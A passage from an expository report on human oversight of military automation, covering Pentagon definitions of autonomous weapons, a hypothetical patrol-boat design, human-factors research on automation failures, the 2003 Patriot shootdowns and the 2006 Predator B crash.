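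Officials also use "in the loop" in other senses. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its unpublished doctrine on targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the document as describing current systems as "human in the loop" because a person initiates their actions. The document also describes future systems in which AI will initiate actions and people will monitor them. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". So the phrase can refer to selecting a target, starting an action or making whichever decisions someone considers critical. If a requirement specifies only "a human in the loop", the developer can choose which of these meanings to apply.

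The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so three of the four hypothetical boats fall outside it. Caton considers this a gap, because a malfunctioning automated convoy truck can injure people much as a stray weapon can. A patrol boat at 30 knots could likewise injure people in a skiff. A program office that worked only from the directive would focus on the gun and might overlook the risk of collision.

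### The case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels focused too much on the computer and too little on how it and its operator work together, and that they obscured how the right division of work changes during a mission. It proposed that designers consider which functions to delegate at each rank and in each phase of the mission, and what trade-offs each choice would involve.

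How much the software should do on the invented boats depends heavily on the phase of the mission. It can do nearly everything on the way to the search area, but when a boat approaches an unknown craft, the operator needs to control the camera and perhaps the boat's distance from the craft. Her rank also limits what she can delegate. She may hand over the steering, but she has no authority to hand over the use of the gun. A single autonomy label for the boat would therefore describe only one phase from one person's point of view.

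Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that autonomy has at least two dimensions. These are self-sufficiency, or what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. A machine can have more of one than the other, and a single number on a scale can't show that mismatch. If a boat can tell a fishing skiff from an attack craft but isn't permitted to act on the result, some of its ability is wasted. A boat that is permitted to act but can't reliably tell them apart is dangerous.

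Bradshaw, Johnson and their colleagues also objected to the assumption that every task belongs either to the person or to the machine. In later work on "coactive design", they started from how people and machines depend on each other during a shared task, and asked what each must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. To identify a contact, for example, the operator asks for a view from astern, the software moves the boat, the operator recognizes fishing nets, and the software confirms that the position is a known fishing ground. Assigning identification to either one alone would omit most of what the designer has to build.

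These criticisms are convincing as advice to designers. Buyers and lawyers, however, have to determine which rules apply to a weapon before anyone has settled the details of every shared task. Schraagen keeps the directive's definition partly because, under the strict definitions, no current weapon would count as autonomous, yet many "highly automated" weapons would remain and be just as lethal. The directive's definition is also close to how people already use the term. He finds its boundaries less sharp than they appear, though, because human programmers also set the parameters by which a so-called autonomous munition recognizes its targets.

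The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary of defense that a rapid update could put American and allied personnel at risk, and asked about any change that would shorten testing or limit human judgment over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so anyone writing a contract around the 2023 definitions should first check whether they still apply.

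On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for keeping the categories and tightening them. It identifies a problem with the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks in the area under the original selection.

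Another problem is the difference between what a weapon can do and how a force uses it. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage, which would put the operator in the loop. The same aircraft could belong to either category, depending on its settings and the unit's procedures. Just Security also warns that contractors will use whichever terms win contracts.

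That last warning gives buyers a reason to ask for more than a category. With graduated autonomy, the category applies to a single mode, so a boat with three modes could fall into more than one category. The contract can name the category that governs the legal review and attach a list of who does what in each mode. If the list changes, buyers can then check whether the category still fits.

### Who changes the mode

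In an adaptable system, a person changes the mode. In an adaptive system, the machine does, on the basis of something it measures, such as the number of contacts, a failing sensor or signs that the operator is overloaded. An adaptable console leaves her in charge but gives her one more job, often at the worst moment. An adaptive one relieves her of that job but can leave her unsure who is doing what. (The next section takes up the effects on performance.)

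Suppose an operator is steering a boat by hand when three contacts appear at once, and adaptive software takes over the steering. If she notices the change, she gains time to study the contacts, but if she doesn't, she may turn the wheel to avoid a buoy and find that nothing happens. It is worse if the software hands back the steering while she is looking at another screen, because then nobody is steering the boat.

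Changing the mode is itself a function, so designers can automate it to different degrees. The software could recommend a change, make it once the operator approves, or make it unless she objects. She could also set the conditions in advance, such as letting the software take over steering whenever she opens a camera view. The software would then make the change, but under a rule she chose and can remember.

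It also matters who can change modes. The captain may want to lock the armed boat out of some modes near a fishing fleet, and a technician may need a mode for harbor trials that no operator should be able to select at sea. The developer can change the arrangement less visibly, through a software update that alters what a mode does without changing its name. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies could sensibly apply that rule to the definition of each mode.

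The table shows three modes for the invented boats. A real version would end with four more columns, giving the display, alarm, time limit and test for each cell, but even this short version settles many questions.

| Function | Manual | Assisted | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and avoid collisions | Operator steers, software warns | Software steers, operator can take over | Software steers, operator can take over |
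| Plan the search route | Operator | Software proposes, operator approves | Software plans within the area she drew and informs her |
| Detect contacts | Software | Software | Software |
| Move closer to a contact | Operator | Software, after she approves | Software, which informs her |
| Point the camera | Operator | Software, after she selects the contact | Software |
| Identify the contact | Operator | Operator, with traffic data from the software | Software suggests a label, operator decides |
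| Select a target and decide to fire | Authorized officer | Authorized officer | Authorized officer |
| Aim the gun | Operator | Software tracks the craft the officer selected | Software tracks the craft the officer selected |
| Change the mode | Operator | Operator | Operator, but software switches to Assisted if the radar fails |
| Act after losing the link | Boat stops, gun locks | Boat returns to where it last had contact, gun locks | Boat finishes the current leg and returns, gun locks |

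Manual mode includes some automation, since software detects the contacts in all three columns. Automation in patrol mode varies by function, with route planning at level 7 on the ten-level scale, identification at level 4, and the decision to fire at level 1. The average, 4, would not help a lawyer assess the decision to fire or a designer assess the route planner.

The armed boat remains semi-autonomous in all three modes because an officer selects every target. The directive would therefore put Manual and Patrol in the same category, although the operator's job differs greatly between them. The table also shows that if the radar fails in Patrol mode, the software switches to Assisted, and the boat stops approaching contacts until the operator approves. She takes on new duties just as she loses her best sensor, so the developer has to check that she can handle them.

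### A target that the operator must veto

Suppose the navy adds a fourth mode to the armed boat. The software classifies a craft as an attacker, shows it to the operator and fires after 60 seconds unless she presses a veto button. A vendor could describe this mode as having a human in the loop, because the operator sees every target before the gun fires.

Under the 2023 definitions, the boat in this mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because the software identified the craft for engagement and the gun can fire without further input from the operator. The operator's veto is an override and doesn't make the weapon semi-autonomous. The mode is at level 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale.

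If the weapon fires when the time runs out, the software can't distinguish the operator's agreement from her absence. It would fire if she studied the craft and deliberately let the time run out, but also if she had fainted or was looking at another boat. In the first case, she may be as responsible for selecting the target as if she had pressed "fire". A useful test for any such design is to ask what the weapon does if the operator does nothing.

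Her workload makes that a practical worry. With the improved console described earlier, she needs ten seconds to notice a contact and 35 to judge it, which leaves 15 seconds to spare in the 60-second window. If another boat reports a contact at the same moment and she spends 55 seconds dealing with that one first, she has five seconds left to notice and judge the craft that the gun is about to hit.

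Changing the default so that the gun fires only if the operator approves would make the boat semi-autonomous and place no new demands on the software. If she missed a contact, the gun would not fire, but she could still press "approve" out of habit without deciding carefully. Waiting for approval would also slow the response to a real attack, which is why navies accept automatic fire from weapons such as Phalanx against missiles.

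The answer could also change if the captain had already selected a particular flotilla of three attack craft and the software only chose which to engage first. The boat would then be working within a specific target group that a person had selected, and the veto would be an extra safeguard on a semi-autonomous weapon. If a fourth craft had since joined the flotilla, the captain's selection would not clearly include it.

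### A boat that loses its link

The other hard case involves no new mode. The hypothetical operator is supervising an unarmed boat in Patrol mode when its data link fails halfway through a search. The software continues the current leg as it would have anyway, but the operator can no longer see or stop the boat, so nobody is on the loop any longer. If autonomy is a relationship between system and operator, as Caton describes it, the boat has become more autonomous without any change in its software.

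Had the boat been in Manual mode, it would have had to stop, drift or use a fallback the developer provided, because losing the link gives a remotely controlled boat no new abilities. The mode a boat is in when the link fails therefore determines what it does next. The operator has to remember which mode each of the four boats was in, because she can't check on the boat itself after the failure.

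For the armed boat, it also matters when the link fails. If it fails before anyone has selected a target, the gun must not choose one. The 2012 directive explicitly required this of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, and the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive listed degraded communications among the causes of failure. If the link fails after the officer has selected a craft and authorized fire, the semi-autonomous category alone does not forbid the shot, because a person has selected the target, much as with a "fire and forget" missile.

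Such weapons already exist. According to Just Security, when Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue toward them after losing the radio signal. The case of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone is more disputed. A United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer rejects that description.

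On the water, a target selection can go out of date quickly. Suppose the selected craft passes behind a headland just as the link fails, and two similar craft come out on the other side. The software may track one of them, but the officer can't confirm that it is the right one. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must end it or obtain further input from the operator. With the link down, the weapon must end the engagement.

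That is why the gun locks in every column of the table, even though the category would sometimes allow it to fire. Under this rule, an enemy who can jam the link can also stop the gun from firing. A navy that finds this unacceptable could let the boat continue an authorized engagement for a few seconds after losing the link, provided its camera has kept the craft in view throughout. Somebody would have to set the number of seconds, and the officer would need to know it before authorizing fire.

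## How people perform as more is delegated to the machine

The hypothetical operator has less to do in Patrol mode than in Manual mode, so she should find four boats easier to manage. But she may not cope better when the software makes a mistake or stops working. Researchers have measured both workload and how operators handle these failures, mostly with students at simulators and occasionally with professionals.

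### Routine work and recovery

The usual starting point is a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 18 earlier experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* describes it in a later article by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the meta-analysis. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when software takes over a larger share of a task or moves to a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analyzing information.

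Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked the results and calculated, on a scale from −1 to +1, how consistently each measure rose or fell as automation increased. Situation awareness here means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

| Measure | Studies | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
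| Performance after it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to make recovery harder when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result is the least certain. Six of the 12 studies found that more automation lowered workload, two found that it raised workload, and four found no relationship. The correlations describe only how consistent the effects were, so a buyer can't use −0.34 to estimate how many seconds an operator will lose.

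The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies that compared software that only analyzes information with software that also helps choose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. But only two of the six appear to have measured recovery, so the second figure is more a reason for caution than a reliable estimate. On the invented boats, route planning moves from the first kind of software to the second when the operator switches from Manual to Assisted mode, because the software then proposes routes, though she still approves each one.

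Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that these findings apply to skilled people doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. In one, Air Force personnel planning routes for uncrewed aircraft did worse with more automation, even in routine conditions. In another, automation made no clear difference to active-duty personnel supervising several uncrewed aircraft. In a third, airline pilots did better with more automation. Only the fourth, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people recovered from a breakdown, and it found no effect. The four studies therefore offer little support for the lumberjack effect among professionals, but three of them could not have detected its more worrying half, poorer recovery when automation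 fails.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale control room simulator, where software gave them varying degrees of help in carrying out procedures. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers found neither the expected change in workload nor worse performance when something failed.

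Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important was that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the software that helped the crew kept working. They also argued that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, which an experienced operator knows anyway, rather than what the readings were at the time. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. It also did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance under failure. Finally, the crews reported feeling more out of touch as the automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

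The first objection seems decisive for recovery from failed automation, which the nuclear experiment didn't test. The experiment did test how crews handle a problem such as a stuck valve when the procedure system is working. An operator is in much the same position if a fast craft suddenly turns toward the invented patrol ship while the software is working normally, and more automation may well help her. If the route planner itself sends a boat toward a reef, the laboratory results are more relevant. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how strong the effect is in real workplaces.

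Two newer experiments complicate the advice that less automation is safer. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the students to decide whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software moved one of the aircraft itself. Over three half-hour sessions, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed six. The students with highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than the others did, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

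Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, used a similar task with 192 participants but let the automation fail only once. This time, the share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting than with software that resolved conflicts itself. Participants with highlighting had apparently come to treat an aircraft without a highlight as safe. Participants who had both kinds of automation did best when only the conflict-resolving software failed, because the highlight still alerted them. They noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than participants who had only the conflict-resolving software.

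The two results may differ because people who see six failures in 90 minutes learn to keep looking, while people who see only one do not. If so, the single-failure result would be closer to real service, where good software seldom fails. That result also suggests a problem with the single list of alerts on the invented operator's console. Although the list automates little and leaves every decision to her, she may never check a craft that does not appear on it.

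### Four ways to miss the same craft

Over-reliance is a loose term for several problems with different causes. One is complacency, the technical term for checking an automated process less often than its reliability warrants. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), with 40 participants in two experiments. Software watched for engine faults while participants steered and managed fuel by hand. Participants caught about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was watching the engine caught nearly all of these faults, so the problem had more to do with how busy people divide their attention than with laziness.

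Automation bias, broadly defined as the tendency to over-rely on automation (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), affects people's judgment. Their review, *Automation bias*, focuses on healthcare and reports that computer aids mostly improve clinical decisions but can also introduce new errors. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the software gave no prompt, and commission errors when they follow a wrong prompt despite evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who flew a simulated mission with and without an aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants with the aid missed about 41 percent of such events, compared with 3 percent for those without it. Many also followed the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

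Even a careful operator who does not overtrust the machine can lose situation awareness. Steering a boat requires knowing where it is, but someone supervising a boat that steers itself has to find that out separately. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that better awareness was associated with moderately better task performance. People may not notice that they have lost awareness. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports an experiment at Macquarie University in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and recognized hazards more slowly than people who were driving themselves. Operators' own reports that they are ready to take over are therefore not enough to show that they are.

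Skill loss takes months or years. Kiernan warns in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems* that it affects decisions as well as manual tasks. She adds that occasional manual work can preserve a skill, but only if the person had already acquired it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning had mostly survived years of automated flight. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument.

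Suppose the hypothetical operator fails to report an attack craft in time. She may have been complacent, not checking the camera on the boat watching it for ten minutes because that boat's software had been right all week. She may have shown automation bias by looking at the picture and accepting the software's label, "fishing". She may have lost situation awareness, recognizing the craft but not knowing that the boat watching it had moved to the far side of an island. Or she may have known all of this but lost the skill to steer the boat into position by hand.

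A refresher course would probably help only with the last of these. Kiernan notes that heavy workload makes people more likely to stop checking automation they trust, and she expects the risk to grow as each operator takes on more vehicles. If a service adds a fifth boat, retraining its operators would not address the added workload.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A simple formula gives an upper limit on how many robots one person can control. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the basic version, which they called fan-out. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of uncrewed aircraft.

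The calculation uses three times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to correct it. Waiting time (WT) is how long the vehicle waits for the operator's attention, for example while she works out what it has been doing.

Say the invented operator has just finished with boat A, which can now run alone for NT. She can spend that period on other boats. Each one takes up IT + WT of it, so she can attend to NT/(IT + WT) other boats before A needs her again. Adding A itself gives the total:

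N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If a boat can run alone for 150 seconds and each intervention takes 50 seconds, N = 150/50 + 1 = 4 when no boat ever waits. With 25 seconds of waiting per intervention, N = 150/75 + 1 = 3.

An operator supervising four boats has no time left to report to the captain or take a break. Each boat runs alone for 150 seconds and then needs her for 50, so four boats fill the whole 200-second cycle. Even one second of waiting lowers the practical limit to three, because she can't supervise part of a boat.

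Now suppose the navy gives her four boats anyway, and that the 25 seconds go to recalling what each boat was doing. Four interventions of 75 seconds take 300 seconds. In that time, each boat runs alone for 150 seconds, gets her attention for 75, and waits for the other 75. One of the four boats is therefore usually waiting for her.

Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting could matter even more. In their simulation, including it cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could manage by up to 67 percent. The main cause was lost situation awareness, meaning that an aircraft needed attention and the operator hadn't realized it. A warning that relies on the operator noticing it can therefore reduce the number of boats she can manage, even if each intervention is quick.

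The formula can rule out an overambitious staffing plan, but it can't show that a plan is safe, partly because it uses averages. Contacts arrive irregularly, and several boats may find the same group of craft at once. In the earlier task analysis, identifying a contact took 90 seconds with the first console and 55 with the improved one. Assuming no waiting, the formula gives 2.7 for an IT of 90 seconds, which rounds down to two boats, and 3.7 for 55 seconds, which rounds down to three. An IT of 50 seconds must therefore be an average that includes many shorter interventions, and it doesn't reflect the operator's workload during the busiest quarter of an hour.

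The calculation also treats all boats as identical and independent, but the armed boat deserves more attention than the others, and two boats searching the same bay can get in each other's way. The calculation leaves out whether she makes the right decision in her 50 seconds, how tired she is, and who covers for her when one boat breaks down and takes all her time.

Automation also affects NT. If better software lets each boat run alone for 300 seconds, the formula gives seven boats. A program office could take this as a reason to remove people. But the operator would see each boat less often, and one faulty software update could affect all seven. In the experiments, automation hurt performance most when it failed, and the formula doesn't account for failure.

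### Changing the division of work during a mission

If heavy automation hurts recovery and light automation overloads people, varying the amount may help. *What to Automate* (2013) traces many of automation's unwelcome effects to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation is one alternative.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), by Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser, compared three groups of participants in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets in pictures from uncrewed aircraft, planned routes for ground robots and answered radio messages. They also had to notice when symbols on the map changed, a continuous check on their awareness. One group had no help, and another had software that recognized targets throughout the mission. In the third group, the software stepped in only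 if a participant's score on noticing map changes fell below a set threshold.

Compared with no help, both constant help and help that depended on participants' performance improved awareness and reduced workload. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload with the performance-based help than with constant help. In *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming* (2011), de Visser and Parasuraman tied the help to the amount of work instead. Participants again reported less workload than with constant help, as well as more trust in the software and more self-confidence. In another experiment in the same paper, people and imperfect target recognition software did better together than either did alone.

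These results favor adaptive help for a busy operator, but they concern software that helped recognize targets. They offer less guidance on a boat that takes over steering from its operator or hands it back. A designer also needs a trigger that works outside the laboratory. A symbol test on the chart would add to the hypothetical operator's work, and by the time her performance drops, she may already have missed something.

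Griffiths and colleagues looked for earlier warning signs by asking participants to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. Participants resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. They resolved more when they trusted the software more than usual, although an earlier study by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. Fatigue and workload therefore look like plausible triggers, but trust doesn't yet. A navy could also let the operator choose the level of automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines gave up rigid rules on automation levels and now let pilots combine autopilot functions as the situation requires.

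### Evidence from military tasks

Little of this research covers the hypothetical operator's job. In *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 38 studies published over about ten years. They classified 22 as work on uncrewed aircraft and five on ground vehicles. Their summary lists one on maritime vehicles, but they write that they found no maritime paper that dealt with human involvement. A developer of patrol boats has to run its own trials or borrow from research on aircraft, which don't pitch in waves and rarely encounter fishermen.

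The closest recent study tested people who do similar work called undersea threat detection, which involves searching sonar images of the seabed, collected by unmanned vehicles, for objects such as mines. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) recruited 41 active-duty personnel formally trained in the task and kept them awake for more than 24 hours. They analyzed results from 36, excluding five whose wakefulness they couldn't confirm. Participants searched once without help while alert, and three more times with software that marked possible targets as they grew more tired. The software missed some real targets and marked some harmless objects, as it would in service.

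Detection accuracy held steady across the assisted sessions, but participants became worse at judging when they were right, and their trust in the software declined. This matters because sonar operators have to attach a confidence rating to each detection, and commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to investigate. The improved console for the invented boats also sends the captain a confidence rating with each label. A rating of "fairly sure" may be less informative at three in the morning than at noon, even if the labels are just as accurate.

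The study doesn't prove that the software kept tired people from making more mistakes, because nobody searched without it while tired. It does suggest that a trial measuring only correct answers would miss an important effect of fatigue.

Keeping people involved can also improve performance in tasks that end in a weapon release. In the experiment for *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer either found and identified a target and left the weapon release to the pilot, or did the whole job. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they controlled the release. The paper recommends leaving that decision with the pilot on performance grounds, apart from any legal or ethical reasons. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* may explain the result. In its experiment on crew tasks, participants'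 eyelids drooped and their pupils narrowed under high automation. The researchers suggest that people with fewer decisions to make fall into a routine and relax.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by how they fly and whether they answer an electronic identification request. An operator has to order each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system launches by itself unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

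On 23 March a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed it was coming for their battery and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the traffic around them. Their training had covered generic threats but not false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified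 the aircraft as its path changed.

The following day, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a radar locked on to him fired a missile at the radar, which was part of a Patriot system. The missile damaged the equipment but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot's software falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer at battalion level then ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

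A person ordered the first launch, relying on a label supplied by the software, but nobody deliberately ordered the second. The Tornado was lost even though the crew that fired on it was "in the loop", in the shorthand of the previous section.

The Defense Science Board examined the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, almost a fifth of the 11 targets. The board noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities for a friendly aircraft to be misidentified, so an error too rare to appear in a test could still occur in a war of a few weeks.

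The board criticized the identification equipment, the poor exchange of information between air defense units, and the way the Army operated Patriot. Engineers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, in which people might react too slowly, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, which it expected to require new software, displays and training.

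John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, led a study of Patriot crews after the shootdowns and later recounted it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He described two faults that reinforced each other. Developers had automated whatever they could without working out what job remained for the crew, which he called undisciplined automation. The Army then trained crews for that job with routine drills that gave them little practice in judging whether the software was right. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley, software updates hadn't solved the problem and operator training didn't cover it.

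The table separates the causes as far as the record allows.

| What went wrong | Aircraft | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending jet | Tornado | Design |
| Identification equipment on the aircraft probably failed | Tornado | Equipment fault |
| The battery had only a relayed link to headquarters | Tornado | Deployment |
| The crew had not practiced recognizing false alarms | Tornado | Training |
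| Software reported a missile that didn't exist | F/A-18 | Design |
| Making the launchers ready also allowed an automatic launch | F/A-18 | Design and operating procedure |
| Operators didn't learn about a known weakness in classification | Both | Training, after design left the weakness in place |

Better training might have saved the Tornado. A crew that knew how often the software mislabeled aircraft, and how few missiles of the reported type Iraq had, would have had a reason to wait, but they would still have had only a minute to overrule a warning that their own lives were in danger, without a good picture of the air traffic. Tighter criteria would have prevented the warning. For the F/A-18, neither training nor doctrine could have prevented the false track, but training could have taught the officer what "ready" would do in automatic mode, and doctrine could have kept the system out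 of that mode while many friendly aircraft were flying.

The shootdowns fit the laboratory findings on automation bias and complacency but can't confirm them, because nobody knows how often crews correctly overruled the software or what other crews would have done in the same minute. Hawley concluded that people are poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and then stepping in at short notice, and that training can only partly make up for this. The crew of the hypothetical armed boat would have to work in the same way if the navy adopted the 60-second veto mode. The operator would have about as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado, while also supervising three other boats.

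## Designing displays, controls and handovers

A crew with one minute to overrule its software depends on what the console shows and on what each control does. In the Patriot cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the displays from the confusion of war. A 2006 crash in Arizona is easier to study because there was no enemy, the night was clear enough for visual flying, and the engine ran normally until the pilot switched consoles.

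### One lever with two jobs

A Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, crashed while US Customs and Border Protection was using it to watch the border with Mexico. The account of the crash comes from *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a lever in the same place, but the levers did different jobs. The pilot's lever opened the fuel valve when it was forward and closed it when it was in the middle. The agent's lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stood in the middle.

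During the 25 April flight, the pilot's console froze and he transferred control to the camera console, which the system allowed. He didn't consult the checklist, which included matching the second console's levers to his own before the transfer. A lever on the camera console was in the middle position, so the transfer closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The camera console normally left engine data off its main display, because a camera operator doesn't need them. A lower screen listed faults, but in no order of urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The second console hadn't frozen, but he couldn't tell. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

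Instead, he sent the aircraft to its lost-link route, the path it flies by itself when it loses contact with the ground. On battery power, the aircraft shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the beacon that reports position and height to air traffic control. It glided below the line of sight of the ground antenna and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

According to the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. Contributing factors included repeated console freezes, poor maintenance and weak oversight. The list does not include the lever, but the first recommendation is to change the design so that nobody can shut down the engine by accident. The table shows the main design features and the changes the board wanted.

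| Design feature | Effect | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| One lever with two functions | Changing consoles cut off the fuel | Make accidental engine shutdown impossible |
| One tone for all faults, and warnings in no order | The pilot didn't recognize the engine failure | Give clear visual and audible warnings of critical faults, ranked by urgency |
| No message when a console freezes | He couldn't tell whether the second console worked | Warn of freezes, and find and correct their causes |
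| Transponder shuts down on battery power | Controllers lost track of the aircraft | Keep the transponder running and tell the pilot if it stops |
| Engine restart needs a line-of-sight link | Nobody could restart the engine once the aircraft was too low | Provide a restart that doesn't need that link |

A Coast Guard crew had also shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft while changing consoles in July 2004, but restarted it. The Nogales pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. He first phoned an instructor in another building and didn't ask the technician beside him to help with the checklist. Better training might have prevented this crash, but the lever would have remained a hazard for other pilots in a hurry.

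One proposal after the accident was to block the transfer whenever the levers are in different positions. That should keep the engine running, but it could also delay a pilot who urgently needs a working console. A frozen console may also report an old lever position, so a safer design would compare the new console's lever with the valve's actual setting on the aircraft, or keep every setting unchanged until the new pilot deliberately moves a control.

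### From operators' stories to requirements

Designers could have learned about the freezes from the staff of that control station. A logbook recorded nine in three months, including two before takeoff on the day of the crash. Staff had come to treat them as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. Before the last flight, they also swapped the main circuit boards between the consoles, which could have moved the fault to the backup.

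The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to turn such experience into requirements. It was written for MITRE, which runs federally funded research centers in the United States. Interviewers talk to at least three to five people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. They spend the first 30 minutes on the job and its hardest decisions, and the rest on how the person and the software would work together.

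Interviewers ask operators about incidents rather than their opinions of screens, such as a time when the system confused them about which mode it was in. They also ask which signs an experienced person uses to tell that things are going wrong, and what the operator would not want a robot to do.

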